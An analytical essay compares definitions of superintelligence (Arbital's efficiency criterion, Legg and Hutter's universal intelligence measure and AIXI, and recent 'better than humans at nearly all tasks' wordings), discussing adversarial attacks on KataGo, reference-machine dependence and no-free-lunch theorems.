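This test avoids most of the trouble with measuring optimisation power. The inequality compares two policies by one agent's utility function, so doubling every utility or adding 50 to each doesn't change the result. The test doesn't require listing the possible outcomes or deciding how big a lead counts as "far". It also doesn't require a common scale for chess and chemistry, because the agent either passes or fails in each domain. Arbital describes an agent that passes in every domain relative to all of humanity as "almost surely superintelligent".

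### Efficient but barely better, and far better but not efficient

The "almost" is needed because a machine can be efficient without being ahead of humans. Suppose three forecasters predict the number of heads in ten tosses of a fair coin, where seeing a toss stands for understanding one of ten considerations that bear on a question. An expert sees the first three tosses, machine A sees the first four, and machine B sees all except the first. Each forecaster counts an unseen toss as half a head, so each unseen toss adds 0.25 to the expected squared error.

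| Forecaster | Tosses seen | Expected squared error | With the expert's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1–3 | 1.75 | |
| Machine A | 1–4 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Machine B | 2–10 | 0.25 | 0 |

Machine A is only slightly better than the expert, but it is efficient because the expert cannot improve its forecast. Machine B is far better than the expert but is not efficient, because if the first toss came up heads, the expert knows that B's forecast is half a head too low. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) makes the same distinction formally, between the value of information on its own and its marginal value to someone who already has other information. Efficiency means that human knowledge has no marginal value to the machine, whatever the size of the machine's lead.

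Arbital's definition makes up for this with breadth, because an agent that is efficient everywhere must have nothing to learn from the specialists in any field, even when they work together. But an agent with only a tiny lead over them could meet this definition without meeting Good's.

A machine can also be strong but inefficient. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any human, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that beat it in more than 97% of games. These opponents won by luring KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well. The most reliable trick is to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and fail to detect that the ring is about to be captured. Human experts learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

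KataGo's developer then added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), and attackers beat all three. The retrained KataGo never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92% of the time with a slight variation on the same trick. A second version went through nine rounds of attack and defence, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power still beat it in 81% of games. People find all these variations about equally easy to defend against. One standard Tseng and colleagues set is that nobody should be able to make the program commit a losing blunder that a human would avoid. This standard is close to instrumental efficiency, and KataGo fails it.

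This also weakens a reader's argument on Arbital that every superintelligence must be efficient. The reader reasoned that an AI would correct any bias it knew about, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at predicting its own remaining errors, so people could never predict an error that it had missed. The second premise contains nearly the whole conclusion. KataGo became superhuman at Go without becoming superhuman at noticing its own mistakes, so that ability needs separate evidence.

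### One efficient market is not enough

Share prices come close to epistemic efficiency, but nobody would call the stock market a superintelligence, because a market does not choose between strategies. Arbital gives the example of designing a nuclear plant that runs on liquid thorium fuel. No one knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market and get back a design that no human could improve.

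Companies whose shares trade at efficient prices are not efficient themselves. A company's share price often jumps when it fires a chief executive whose mistakes had been obvious to traders for years. Traders can make money by correcting the price, but not by correcting the company's strategy, so the bad strategy survives. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* grants that companies are strongly superhuman at work that can be divided among many people, as when Boeing designs a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. Strategy is harder to divide. Kasparov, for example, won a game of chess against "the World". Yudkowsky's account excludes companies because people can see what they are doing wrong. Bostrom's 1998 paper also excluded them, but for a different reason.

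### Checking for efficiency

One predictable error is enough to show that a system is inefficient, and people can sometimes find one without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, gave the superhuman chess engine Leela Chess Zero pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as a board without pawns and the same board rotated. The two evaluations usually agreed closely, but in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions they differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), and in some cases by far more.

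Suppose an engine gives White a 90% chance of winning in one position and 20% in the same position rotated. Someone who has never played chess can improve on this by replacing both numbers with 55%, which reduces the sum of the two squared errors by (0.9 − 0.2)² ÷ 2 = 0.245, whatever the true chance is. With nothing else to go on, the person should also expect the higher estimate to be too high and the lower one too low, which is the kind of prediction that epistemic efficiency rules out.

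Showing that a system is efficient is much harder, because it means showing that no correction exists. One practical approach is to add human advice and see whether the results improve. Arbital's longer list suggests that human advice stopped helping chess programs around 2016, when human-computer teams were starting to lose to computers alone. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (early 2026) tested how well people and language models could predict the outcomes of a set of business ventures. It found that combining the best human's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was no better than using the model alone.

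Such results can also mean that people have useful knowledge but apply it badly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which, when the AI was the stronger partner, people and AI together did worse than the AI alone by about half a standard deviation, partly because people discount the AI's advice when it is right. Averages also hide differences between people, which matters because efficiency is a claim about everyone. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), people forecasting alone had an average error score of 14.7, far worse than the models. Some of those who worked with an AI matched or beat the market's score of 3.5, while others did much worse. The successful ones scored higher on intellectual humility, so they may have added something of their own, or they may just have known when to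 leave a good forecast alone.

A deeper problem arises when people cannot understand the system's choices. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone from the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. Without knowing the physics, this person would see no reason for it to work and might sensibly prefer to bring in cool water from the river. If they applied the inequality above using their own estimates, they would wrongly judge the air conditioner to be the worse option.

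The defence is that people can judge a choice by who made it. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imagined player that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that a human opponent assigns to Deep Blue's possible moves. The opponent's forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both players. But a surprising move by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something good, so the opponent should expect to do worse than before, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a bad one.

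This reasoning is sound when a player's choices are already known to be good, but it can't show that they are. That requires a record of results. Chess games end quickly and provide thousands of results, whereas a fifty-year economic plan provides only one, after decades. Even a long record can mislead. Someone who trusted KataGo's record would have mistaken its blunder of neglecting the threatened ring for a deep idea.

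### The margin returns

"Strongly superhuman" means better by "a significant margin", so the rule Yudkowsky built on the five grades again relies on the word "significant", which the definition of efficiency did not need. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* is inconsistent about this. In one place it defines superintelligence as performing strictly better than all humans on every cognitive problem. That definition needs no margin, but no machine can meet it, because humans can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly. Elsewhere on the page, a superintelligence is expected to be strongly superhuman in many domains and efficient in every domain. This version works best. It needs no exception for tic-tac-toe, since nobody can correct a perfect player, and the machine that forgot one item in the memory test can pass as long as no human could have told which answer was wrong. But it still requires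 a large lead in "many" domains, without specifying how many or how large.

The longer list offers two ways to understand "strongly". One is performing orders of magnitude better, as in arithmetic, where a computer can be billions of times faster. This applies only where there is a suitable scale and enough room to improve on human performance. The other is that people do not understand the principles by which the machine wins and are shocked by how it wins. After playing AlphaGo, Go masters who had thought themselves one or two handicap stones weaker than a perfect player revised their estimate to three or four. But surprise is a poor measure of the margin because, as Arbital acknowledges, a program that searches in an unfamiliar way can surprise people while playing worse than they do.

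One commenter on Arbital doubted that efficiency marks an important threshold, because neither the safety problem nor the economic value of AI seems to change in kind when a system becomes better than people in every way. It only becomes harder for humans to contribute anything useful. A respondent conceded that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs, but defended it as a plausible result of enough cognitive power and as a quick answer to anyone who predicts that a very capable AI will overlook an obvious strategy. Yudkowsky likewise expects most problems with controlling AI to appear before full superintelligence. A machine with one weakness as glaring as KataGo's would not count as efficient, but people could not safely assume that they would find the weakness in time.

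## Defined as a high average over all computable tasks

A lead in "many" domains has little meaning without a way to count them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) avoids counting domains by taking a weighted average of performance over every task that a computer could set. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both now work at Google DeepMind, also co-wrote the report by Genewein and colleagues, which uses this average to place AGI, superintelligence and a theoretical maximum on one scale.

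### The formula

In this framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, the agent should always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

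The reward comes from the environment, so each environment fixes a goal as well as a set of facts. Yudkowsky and Soares leave the goal open, which makes it hard to compare two agents that want different things. Legg and Hutter test every agent on the same goals, which are all the goals a program can express. They also limit the total reward in any environment to at most 1, however long it lasts, so they don't have to choose how much an agent should care about the distant future. If rewards lost 5% of their value at each step, an agent would hardly plan more than twenty steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

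The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

- π is any rule that picks an action, or gives a probability for each action, in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer can calculate and whose rewards add up to at most 1.
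- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which determines its weight.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints it. A trillion zeros have a low complexity, because a few lines of code can print them. The results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion, because there are far fewer short programs than possible results. For an environment, K is roughly the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 3 has a weight of 1/8, and one with a complexity of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024. The programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, which guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

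Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the next. Because simple environments get more weight, an agent that predicts 10 scores higher than one that predicts 58.

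Such a bet can go wrong in a particular environment. Suppose a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note after every yes. A sensible person soon says yes every time. If the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth note, someone not intelligent enough to see the pattern may survive by luck. Averaging over many environments keeps this sort of luck from affecting the score much.

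The weights depend only on how long a description each environment needs, which doesn't determine how hard the environment is. A simple environment may be hard, and an extremely complicated one may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### Which agents score high

Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets almost no reward in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program, which keeps a table of the average reward that followed each action after each observation. Nine times out of ten the program picks the action with the best record, and otherwise it picks one at random. It would lose every game of chess against Deep Blue, but it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. A version that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores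 higher again.

Nobody knows how people would score on this scale. Legg and Hutter expected humans to do well in extremely simple environments, but noted that much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from the human senses. They wondered whether people might score no higher than some learning algorithms. This is a problem for a definition of superintelligence, because we can't say what score counts as "far above human" without knowing the human score.

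The score doesn't depend on the resources an agent uses. Yudkowsky wanted to divide optimisation power by the resources used. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain. They would even count an impossibly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent, provided it worked.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

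The score can also be read as the reward an agent can expect before a lottery assigns it an environment. Each environment's weight is its probability of being drawn, and sometimes the lottery assigns no environment and the agent gets no reward. To get the highest possible score, an agent should therefore treat the lottery's probabilities as its own beliefs and plan accordingly.

Hutter had already defined an agent that does this, called AIXI. It is essentially the ideal agent in Bostrom's book, with the weights as its starting probabilities and total reward as its utility. It learns by Solomonoff induction and chooses actions by looking ahead over every possible course of future actions and observations.

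A miniature version shows how the two parts work together. Suppose there are only two environments, each with two buttons and ten rounds, and 0.1 at stake in each round. In the first, which has a weight of 1/2, only the left button pays. In the second, with a weight of 1/4, only the right button does. AIXI presses left. If it gets paid, it keeps pressing left. If not, it knows that it is in the second environment and presses right nine times. Its score is

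1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.725.

An agent that started with the right button would score 0.70, and one that always pressed left would score 0.5. No agent can reach 0.75, because none can tell the environments apart before the first press. AIXI has the best average, although the agent that starts with the right button does better in the second environment. AIXI also needs no separate instruction to explore. As Genewein and colleagues explain, it tries something new when it expects the information to gain more reward than the attempt loses, and stops when it is certain enough.

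No computer can run AIXI. Finding the complexity of an environment would require ruling out every shorter program, but some programs run forever, and no general method can tell which ones. Even if all the complexities were known, the sum over possible futures would be far too large to compute. Programs can approximate AIXI more closely with more computing power, but according to Genewein and colleagues, the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains in intelligence.

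The score itself is incomputable for the same reason. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by generating random programs, using them as test environments and weighting the results by program length. They also suggested a computable measure of complexity that counts a program's running time as well as its length. In the C-test, an existing test of this kind, people or machines continue series of letters, such as a, d, g, j, that are rated by complexity. The test involves no actions, so it covers only prediction. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) took up the harder task of turning the full measure into a practical test.

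### A continuum without a threshold

Genewein and colleagues use the score to connect AGI and ASI, as they define them, with "universal AI", which is AIXI, at the top of the scale. They argue that because intelligence is a continuum under this measure, they don't need to say exactly where AGI or ASI begins. A rough description of each is enough, as long as their scores differ significantly.

That is reasonable for their purpose, because they can study how AI might get from one level to the other without fixing the exact boundary between them. But nobody has calculated the score of a person, a group of experts or a modern AI system, and Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally. The score gives them a reason to think there are levels of intelligence above AGI, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular system has reached one of them.

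AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no data, whereas a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, so comparing the two takes some care. Genewein and colleagues would compare AIXI with the model's design and training method, or give AIXI the same training data. A specialised system might still win on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI eventually overtakes it as the tests become broader.

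With ideal algorithms, the average score would rise steadily as computing power grew, but Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may be much better at some tasks than others and improve unevenly. A small rise in the average could therefore hide a huge jump in one dangerous ability.

### The weights depend on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In the theory, that language is set by a "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Any such machine can imitate any other by using an interpreter, so switching machines changes a string's complexity by at most the length of the interpreter. The change hardly matters for a string with a complexity of a trillion bits, but it matters much more for the weights, which halve with each extra bit of complexity. An interpreter of only 20 bits could change a weight by a factor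 of about a million.

Even a change of two bits can reverse a ranking. Suppose an AI system scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while a human scores 0.4 and 0.6.

| Complexities of the two environments | System's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.9/2 + 0.2/8 = 0.475 | 0.4/2 + 0.6/8 = 0.275 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.9/8 + 0.2/2 = 0.2125 | 0.4/8 + 0.6/2 = 0.35 |

The system is well ahead on one reference machine and well behind on the other, although neither its abilities nor the human's have changed.

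Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine was simple. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be large. They proved that on a suitable reference machine any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score. They also proved, in a result titled "Some AIXIs are stupid", that AIXI can get nearly the lowest possible score on one machine if it uses another for its beliefs.

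The proof relies on a "dogmatic prior". For any policy, however bad, there is a reference machine that gives a weight of 0.5 to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward after the first deviation. All the normal environments together get a weight of 0.005. If AIXI deviates, it can get a reward only in the normal environments, whose share of the total weight is 0.005/0.505, or just under 0.01. So AIXI follows the policy as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 by doing so. It never learns that deviating would go unpunished, because both kinds of environment look the same to an agent that follows the policy. If the policy is to predict every third bit of a sequence correctly and get the rest wrong, AIXI will do worse than random guessing.

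A poor choice of reference machine does much less harm when the task is only prediction. The forecaster makes a limited number of extra mistakes, because it keeps receiving data whatever it believes. But an agent that avoids an action because it expects a bad result gets no data about that action. One remedy is to force the agent to explore, but Leike and Hutter note that it must then take actions it knows are very likely to turn out extremely badly.

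Leike and Hutter also give an example that undermines the idea of a continuum. Suppose an environment with a weight of 0.999 gives the maximum reward forever if the agent's first action is A, and no reward ever if it is B. Every agent that always begins with A then scores more than 0.999, and every agent that always begins with B scores less than 0.001, leaving a gap between the two groups. Intelligence forms a useful continuum only on a well-chosen reference machine, so Genewein and colleagues rely on a choice of machine that nobody has yet made.

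Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule that picks out the natural ones. One possible rule is that the chosen machine should need only a short interpreter to run an ordinary machine's programs. The dogmatic machine in the example meets this condition, since about seven bits are enough. The reverse condition could be added, but somebody would still have to decide which machine counts as ordinary. The physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by asking which machines other machines can most easily imitate, but found that the calculation has no stable answer.

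Other researchers have looked for weaker conditions. Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) suggests requiring symmetry, for example by giving every environment the same weight as a mirror image with high and low rewards swapped. A threat of punishment for disobedience would then come with an equally likely promise of reward for it. That should prevent the dogmatic trick, but it would not settle how much chess should count compared with chemistry.

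*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) proposes using a language model as the reference machine. A model that always picks its most likely next word is predictable enough for this role, and its written reasoning can serve as working memory. Familiar human subjects would probably then count as simple, and the measure would depend on one model and its training data.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) measure complexity relative to an "information vantage point" instead of seeking an absolute measure of simplicity. The vantage point is a reference machine that can look up everything the observer already has access to. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has a copy can specify it with the words "text of *Hamlet*". The choice of language then matters much less, because the machine can look up any language the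 observer can use. They prove that, apart from a fixed constant, another forecaster can get a better logarithmic score only to the extent that its program contains information about the data that the observer lacks, such as the answers to a test.

This is a good answer for prediction, but the theorem doesn't cover action, which is where the dogmatic prior causes problems. The answer also makes the measure explicitly relative to an observer. To compare a person with a machine, someone would have to decide whose information to use, and that choice could again affect which one scores higher.

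### No free lunch

Another objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern averages over all possible problems, weighted equally. Ebtekar and colleagues prove one by counting. They consider all the functions that turn a whole number from 0 to 18 into a whole number in the same range. Someone learns that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11, and has to guess what 0 gives. Of the 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, exactly 19¹⁵ give each possible answer. If all the functions are equally likely, every method of guessing is right one time in 19, including one that picks the natural answer, 0.

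The same is true of searching for the highest point of an unknown landscape. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) describes a result by David Wolpert and William Macready for methods that never check the same place twice. If every landscape is equally likely, a method that always climbs finds the top no sooner, on average, than one that always descends. Under such an average, no agent could be better than another at prediction or search, so the word "superintelligence" would apply to nothing.

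Legg and Hutter answered that the theorems do not apply because their weights are not equal. They added that they knew of no similar theorem for their own measure. A year later Hibbard proved one for a finite version of it, and took this as a reason to look for a less abstract measure. Everitt and colleagues proved that some search methods do beat others under the simplicity weighting itself, but by a surprisingly small margin.

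The reason is that some problems are simple to describe but hard to solve. If one of a million boxes contains a prize, it takes only about 20 bits to say which, so every arrangement is simple. But opening an empty box gives no clue about the others, so any searcher needs about 500,000 tries on average. Because such problems keep some of the weight, the average search time has to grow in proportion to the number of boxes, whatever the method. Everitt and colleagues warn against making too much of this, since the constant of proportionality may be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and can differ greatly between methods. The theorem allows an agent to search far better than people do, but not to make every simple problem easy.

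The theorems leave open the harder question of what justifies the weights. Ebtekar and colleagues show that appealing to the past success of simple theories is circular, because learning which kinds of problem to expect is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting applies. They imagine a population of creatures, each born with one of the functions on the numbers from 0 to 18. Each day the creatures are given a new number, and only those that answer with the same number survive. After three days all the survivors have a perfect record, but if the original population contained every function equally often, their chance of surviving the fourth day is still one in 19.

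Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, are less troubled by this. They argue that the theorems matter in practice only if real problems are distributed in a way that doesn't suit the learner, and that a preference for simplicity is sufficient when the data are simple. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what "simple" is relative to, though they don't dispute that the preference works. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports judging intelligence over a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Someone who takes that position can keep the weighted sum but needs weights that aren't based on simplicity.

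In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use the theorems to argue that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry will not match a specialist at proteins unless it develops specialised parts. That may well be true, but limited resources and conflicts between tasks are better reasons for it than the theorems, because a specialist has no advantage on average either when all tasks are weighted equally.

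### All computable worlds, or this one

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine and on the preference for simplicity, the score would be a very poor guide to performance in any particular complex environment. An environment that takes 100 bits to describe can change an agent's score by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which has thirty zeros after the decimal point. A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters, and a realistic model of a hospital or a stock exchange would presumably need far more. Two agents' scores could therefore agree to many decimal places even if one ran the hospital very well and the other killed the patients.

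The best defence is that an agent can hardly do well across a vast range of simple environments without being good at learning, and that this skill should carry over to complicated ones. This is plausible, but a high average doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn. Leike and Hutter, who give later rewards less weight, prove that an agent can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by memorising what AIXI would do for a certain number of steps and then repeating any one action. Such an agent would need an absurdly large lookup table and would learn nothing.

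Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for AI meant to be useful in this one. They suggest limiting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". Excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI, because the proofs depend on the full set. A milder option is to keep every task but give more weight to the ones people care about, for example by choosing a different reference machine. Both options require someone to decide what people care about, so the measure would lose much of the independence from culture and species that Legg and Hutter wanted.

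Games are one way to make the restriction concrete. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, proposed a finite-time version of the measure that draws its games from a language designed to favour suitable ones. *AI GameStore* (2026) considers all the games that people might make for each other, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread them. It argues that a universal distribution puts most of its weight on games that nobody would build or enjoy. It compares a machine with a typical human given the same amount of play.

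This makes the human score measurable, which Legg and Hutter could not do. But every game in the set must be one that at least some people can learn and enjoy, so the test is better for judging whether a machine has reached human level than how far it has passed it. A machine that mastered all the games might be slightly or enormously better than people at work that no human could learn to do.

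## Defined as beating humans at nearly every task

Most documents that mention superintelligence today define it as an AI that does better than people at nearly every cognitive task. This definition needs no formula, reference machine or list of possible outcomes, and anyone can picture a machine competing with a person. But someone still has to choose the tasks and the people to compare the AI with.

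### The wordings now in use

Google DeepMind researchers wrote the most elaborate version of this definition. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems on performance and generality, in a scheme usually known as Levels of AGI. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms every human. Artificial superintelligence is superhuman across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A sequel, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), keeps these levels but bases a system's level on its weakest abilities.

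Other sources define superintelligence in a single sentence, and sometimes in two that don't match. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for deterring states from racing to dominate AI, begins with AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", but its summary drops "vastly" and describes AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a petition for a prohibition, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement of the campaign, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, describes systems that outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A system slightly better than everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet the announcement's definition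 but fall far short of the petition's.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2025) set a higher bar. They require a system "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks", and define "much" as a multiple of the gap between the best humans and the median professional. They have a lower milestone for AI that is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all of these tasks. A system just past that milestone could already be a superintelligence by the 2023 levels, so two forecasters who agree completely about the technology may give different dates for "superintelligence".

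OpenAI has changed what it compares superintelligence with. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) used the word for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". According to The Decoder, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) defines superintelligence as AI systems that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have help from AI. A Fortune article, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), mentioned only outperforming the smartest humans and left out the condition about help from AI.

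A more technical proposal, *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), requires a superintelligence to beat teams of experts in every family of tasks tested, among other conditions.

| Source | Domains | Comparator | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | every human | none |
| Morris and colleagues, 2026 | the floor of the whole profile | average adults or experts, for the profile | none |
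| Hendrycks and colleagues, abstract | nearly all cognitive tasks | humans | "vastly" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, summary | nearly every domain | humans | none |
| Future of Life Institute, statement | essentially all cognitive tasks | all humans | "significantly" |
| Future of Life Institute, announcement | most cognitive tasks | all humans | none |
| AI Futures | virtually all cognitive tasks | the best humans | "much", with a formula |
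| Genewein and colleagues | virtually all tasks of human interest | large groups of experts | reliably better, in perhaps a tenth of the time |
| OpenAI, 2023 | not stated | AGI | "dramatically" |
| OpenAI, 2026, according to The Decoder | not stated | the smartest humans, with AI | none |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* | every task family tested | teams of experts or the best automated systems | statistically significant |

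Five of the eleven wordings have no margin, so a system could meet them by being only slightly better than humans. The margin in the last row is less exact than it looks, because it depends on the number of tasks as well as the size of the lead. It is the system's average lead in a family of tasks divided by the standard error of that lead, and a typical pass mark is 2. Suppose the lead averages 0.01 across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 25 tasks, the standard error is 0.1 ÷ 5 = 0.02 and the result is 0.5, which fails. With 400 tasks, the standard error is 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.005 and the result is 2, which passes. The average lead is the same in both tests, but the examiners can be more certain after the longer one that the system is ahead at all.

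### Counting "virtually all"

The word "cognitive" excludes some tasks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo and two colleagues, leaves out tasks that need direct physical interaction but includes giving people instructions about physical work. An AI might therefore have to manage a garage, though it would not have to repair the cars itself. Under the 2023 levels, physical skill is a bonus, but an AI must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help.

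That still leaves an enormous number of tasks, and Morris and colleagues describe three ways to list them in their 2026 paper. The first is to list cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, which gives about ten to twenty entries. The second is to list practical skills, which can give far more. The American database O*NET has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart, ESCO, has about 14,000 skills. The third is to record what people use AI for. This list is the most closely tied to economic effects, but it changes whenever the economy does.

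The choice can change the verdict on a system. Suppose there are 100 skills, a system is superhuman at 95 of them, and every job needs five skills picked at random. The share of jobs in which the system has no weak skill is

(95 × 94 × 93 × 92 × 91) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.77.

So the system beats humans at 95% of skills, which sounds like "virtually all", but nearly a quarter of jobs require at least one skill at which it is weak. The real proportion depends on which skills those are, because a poor memory would affect most jobs and a poor sense of rhythm very few.

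Splitting a domain into smaller ones can also easily raise a system's score. A system that is superhuman in 18 of 20 domains scores 90%. If the examiners split mathematics, one of those 18, into 21 branches and the system is superhuman in all of them, it scores 38 out of 40, or 95%.

Someone therefore has to decide which tasks matter and how finely to divide them. Bostrom's 2014 definition refers to domains "of interest" and Genewein and colleagues refer to tasks of human interest and activity, but neither definition specifies whose interest settles a disagreement. For their 2023 levels, Morris and colleagues call for tasks that people value for economic, social, artistic or other reasons, even if those tasks are hard to grade. They wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers could keep adding tasks, with a framework for agreeing on them, but did not propose the benchmark itself. *Definitional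 alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of benchmarks, which leaves revisions to someone's discretion when a decision may depend on them.

This discretion could bias the result in either direction. If testers keep adding tasks because current systems fail them, a system's success rate will fall even as it improves. Testers could also add tasks that humans cannot do but an AI might, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals (both examples from the 2023 paper). With enough of these on the list, almost any capable machine would look superintelligent. Restricting the list to tasks people already do avoids the second problem, but leaves out some of the abilities that would most distinguish a superintelligence from us.

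Even with an agreed list of tasks, a definition must specify what percentage counts as "virtually all". Morris and colleagues decline to give a figure, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, because individual people also have uneven abilities and still count as generally intelligent. Their scheme divides systems only into "narrow" and "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised this division and proposed five levels of generality instead. More levels would describe an uneven system better, but a law that applied only to superintelligence would still have to use one of the boundaries between levels as its threshold.

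### One weak domain

Some definitions allow no weakness. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), a paper on game theory, requires a superhuman AGI to outperform a representative human player in at least one game and never be outperformed in any other. Human experts must also judge that its strategy is never below average. A system that lost to this player in a single game would fail, however far ahead it was elsewhere. But the definition requires almost no superiority, so a system that won at draughts and tied at everything else could pass.

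The 2026 sequel rates a system by its floor, meaning its lowest result, which has a similar effect. Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two tests of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a mathematics contest the model scored 13.2, while human experts averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. The model was therefore (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above their average, in roughly the top 3%. On a set of visual puzzles it was 1.02 standard deviations below the human average, in about the bottom 16%. Averaging the two results puts the model ahead of people, but its floor puts it behind them. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was ahead on both tests, by 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations.

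Other results show how much one gap can matter. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, divided human cognition into ten equally weighted domains and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a total of 57%. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. A model with the same zero and full marks in the other nine domains would score 90%. It could not learn its colleagues' names, even though nine domains out of ten might count as "nearly all". Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring 100% for AGI.

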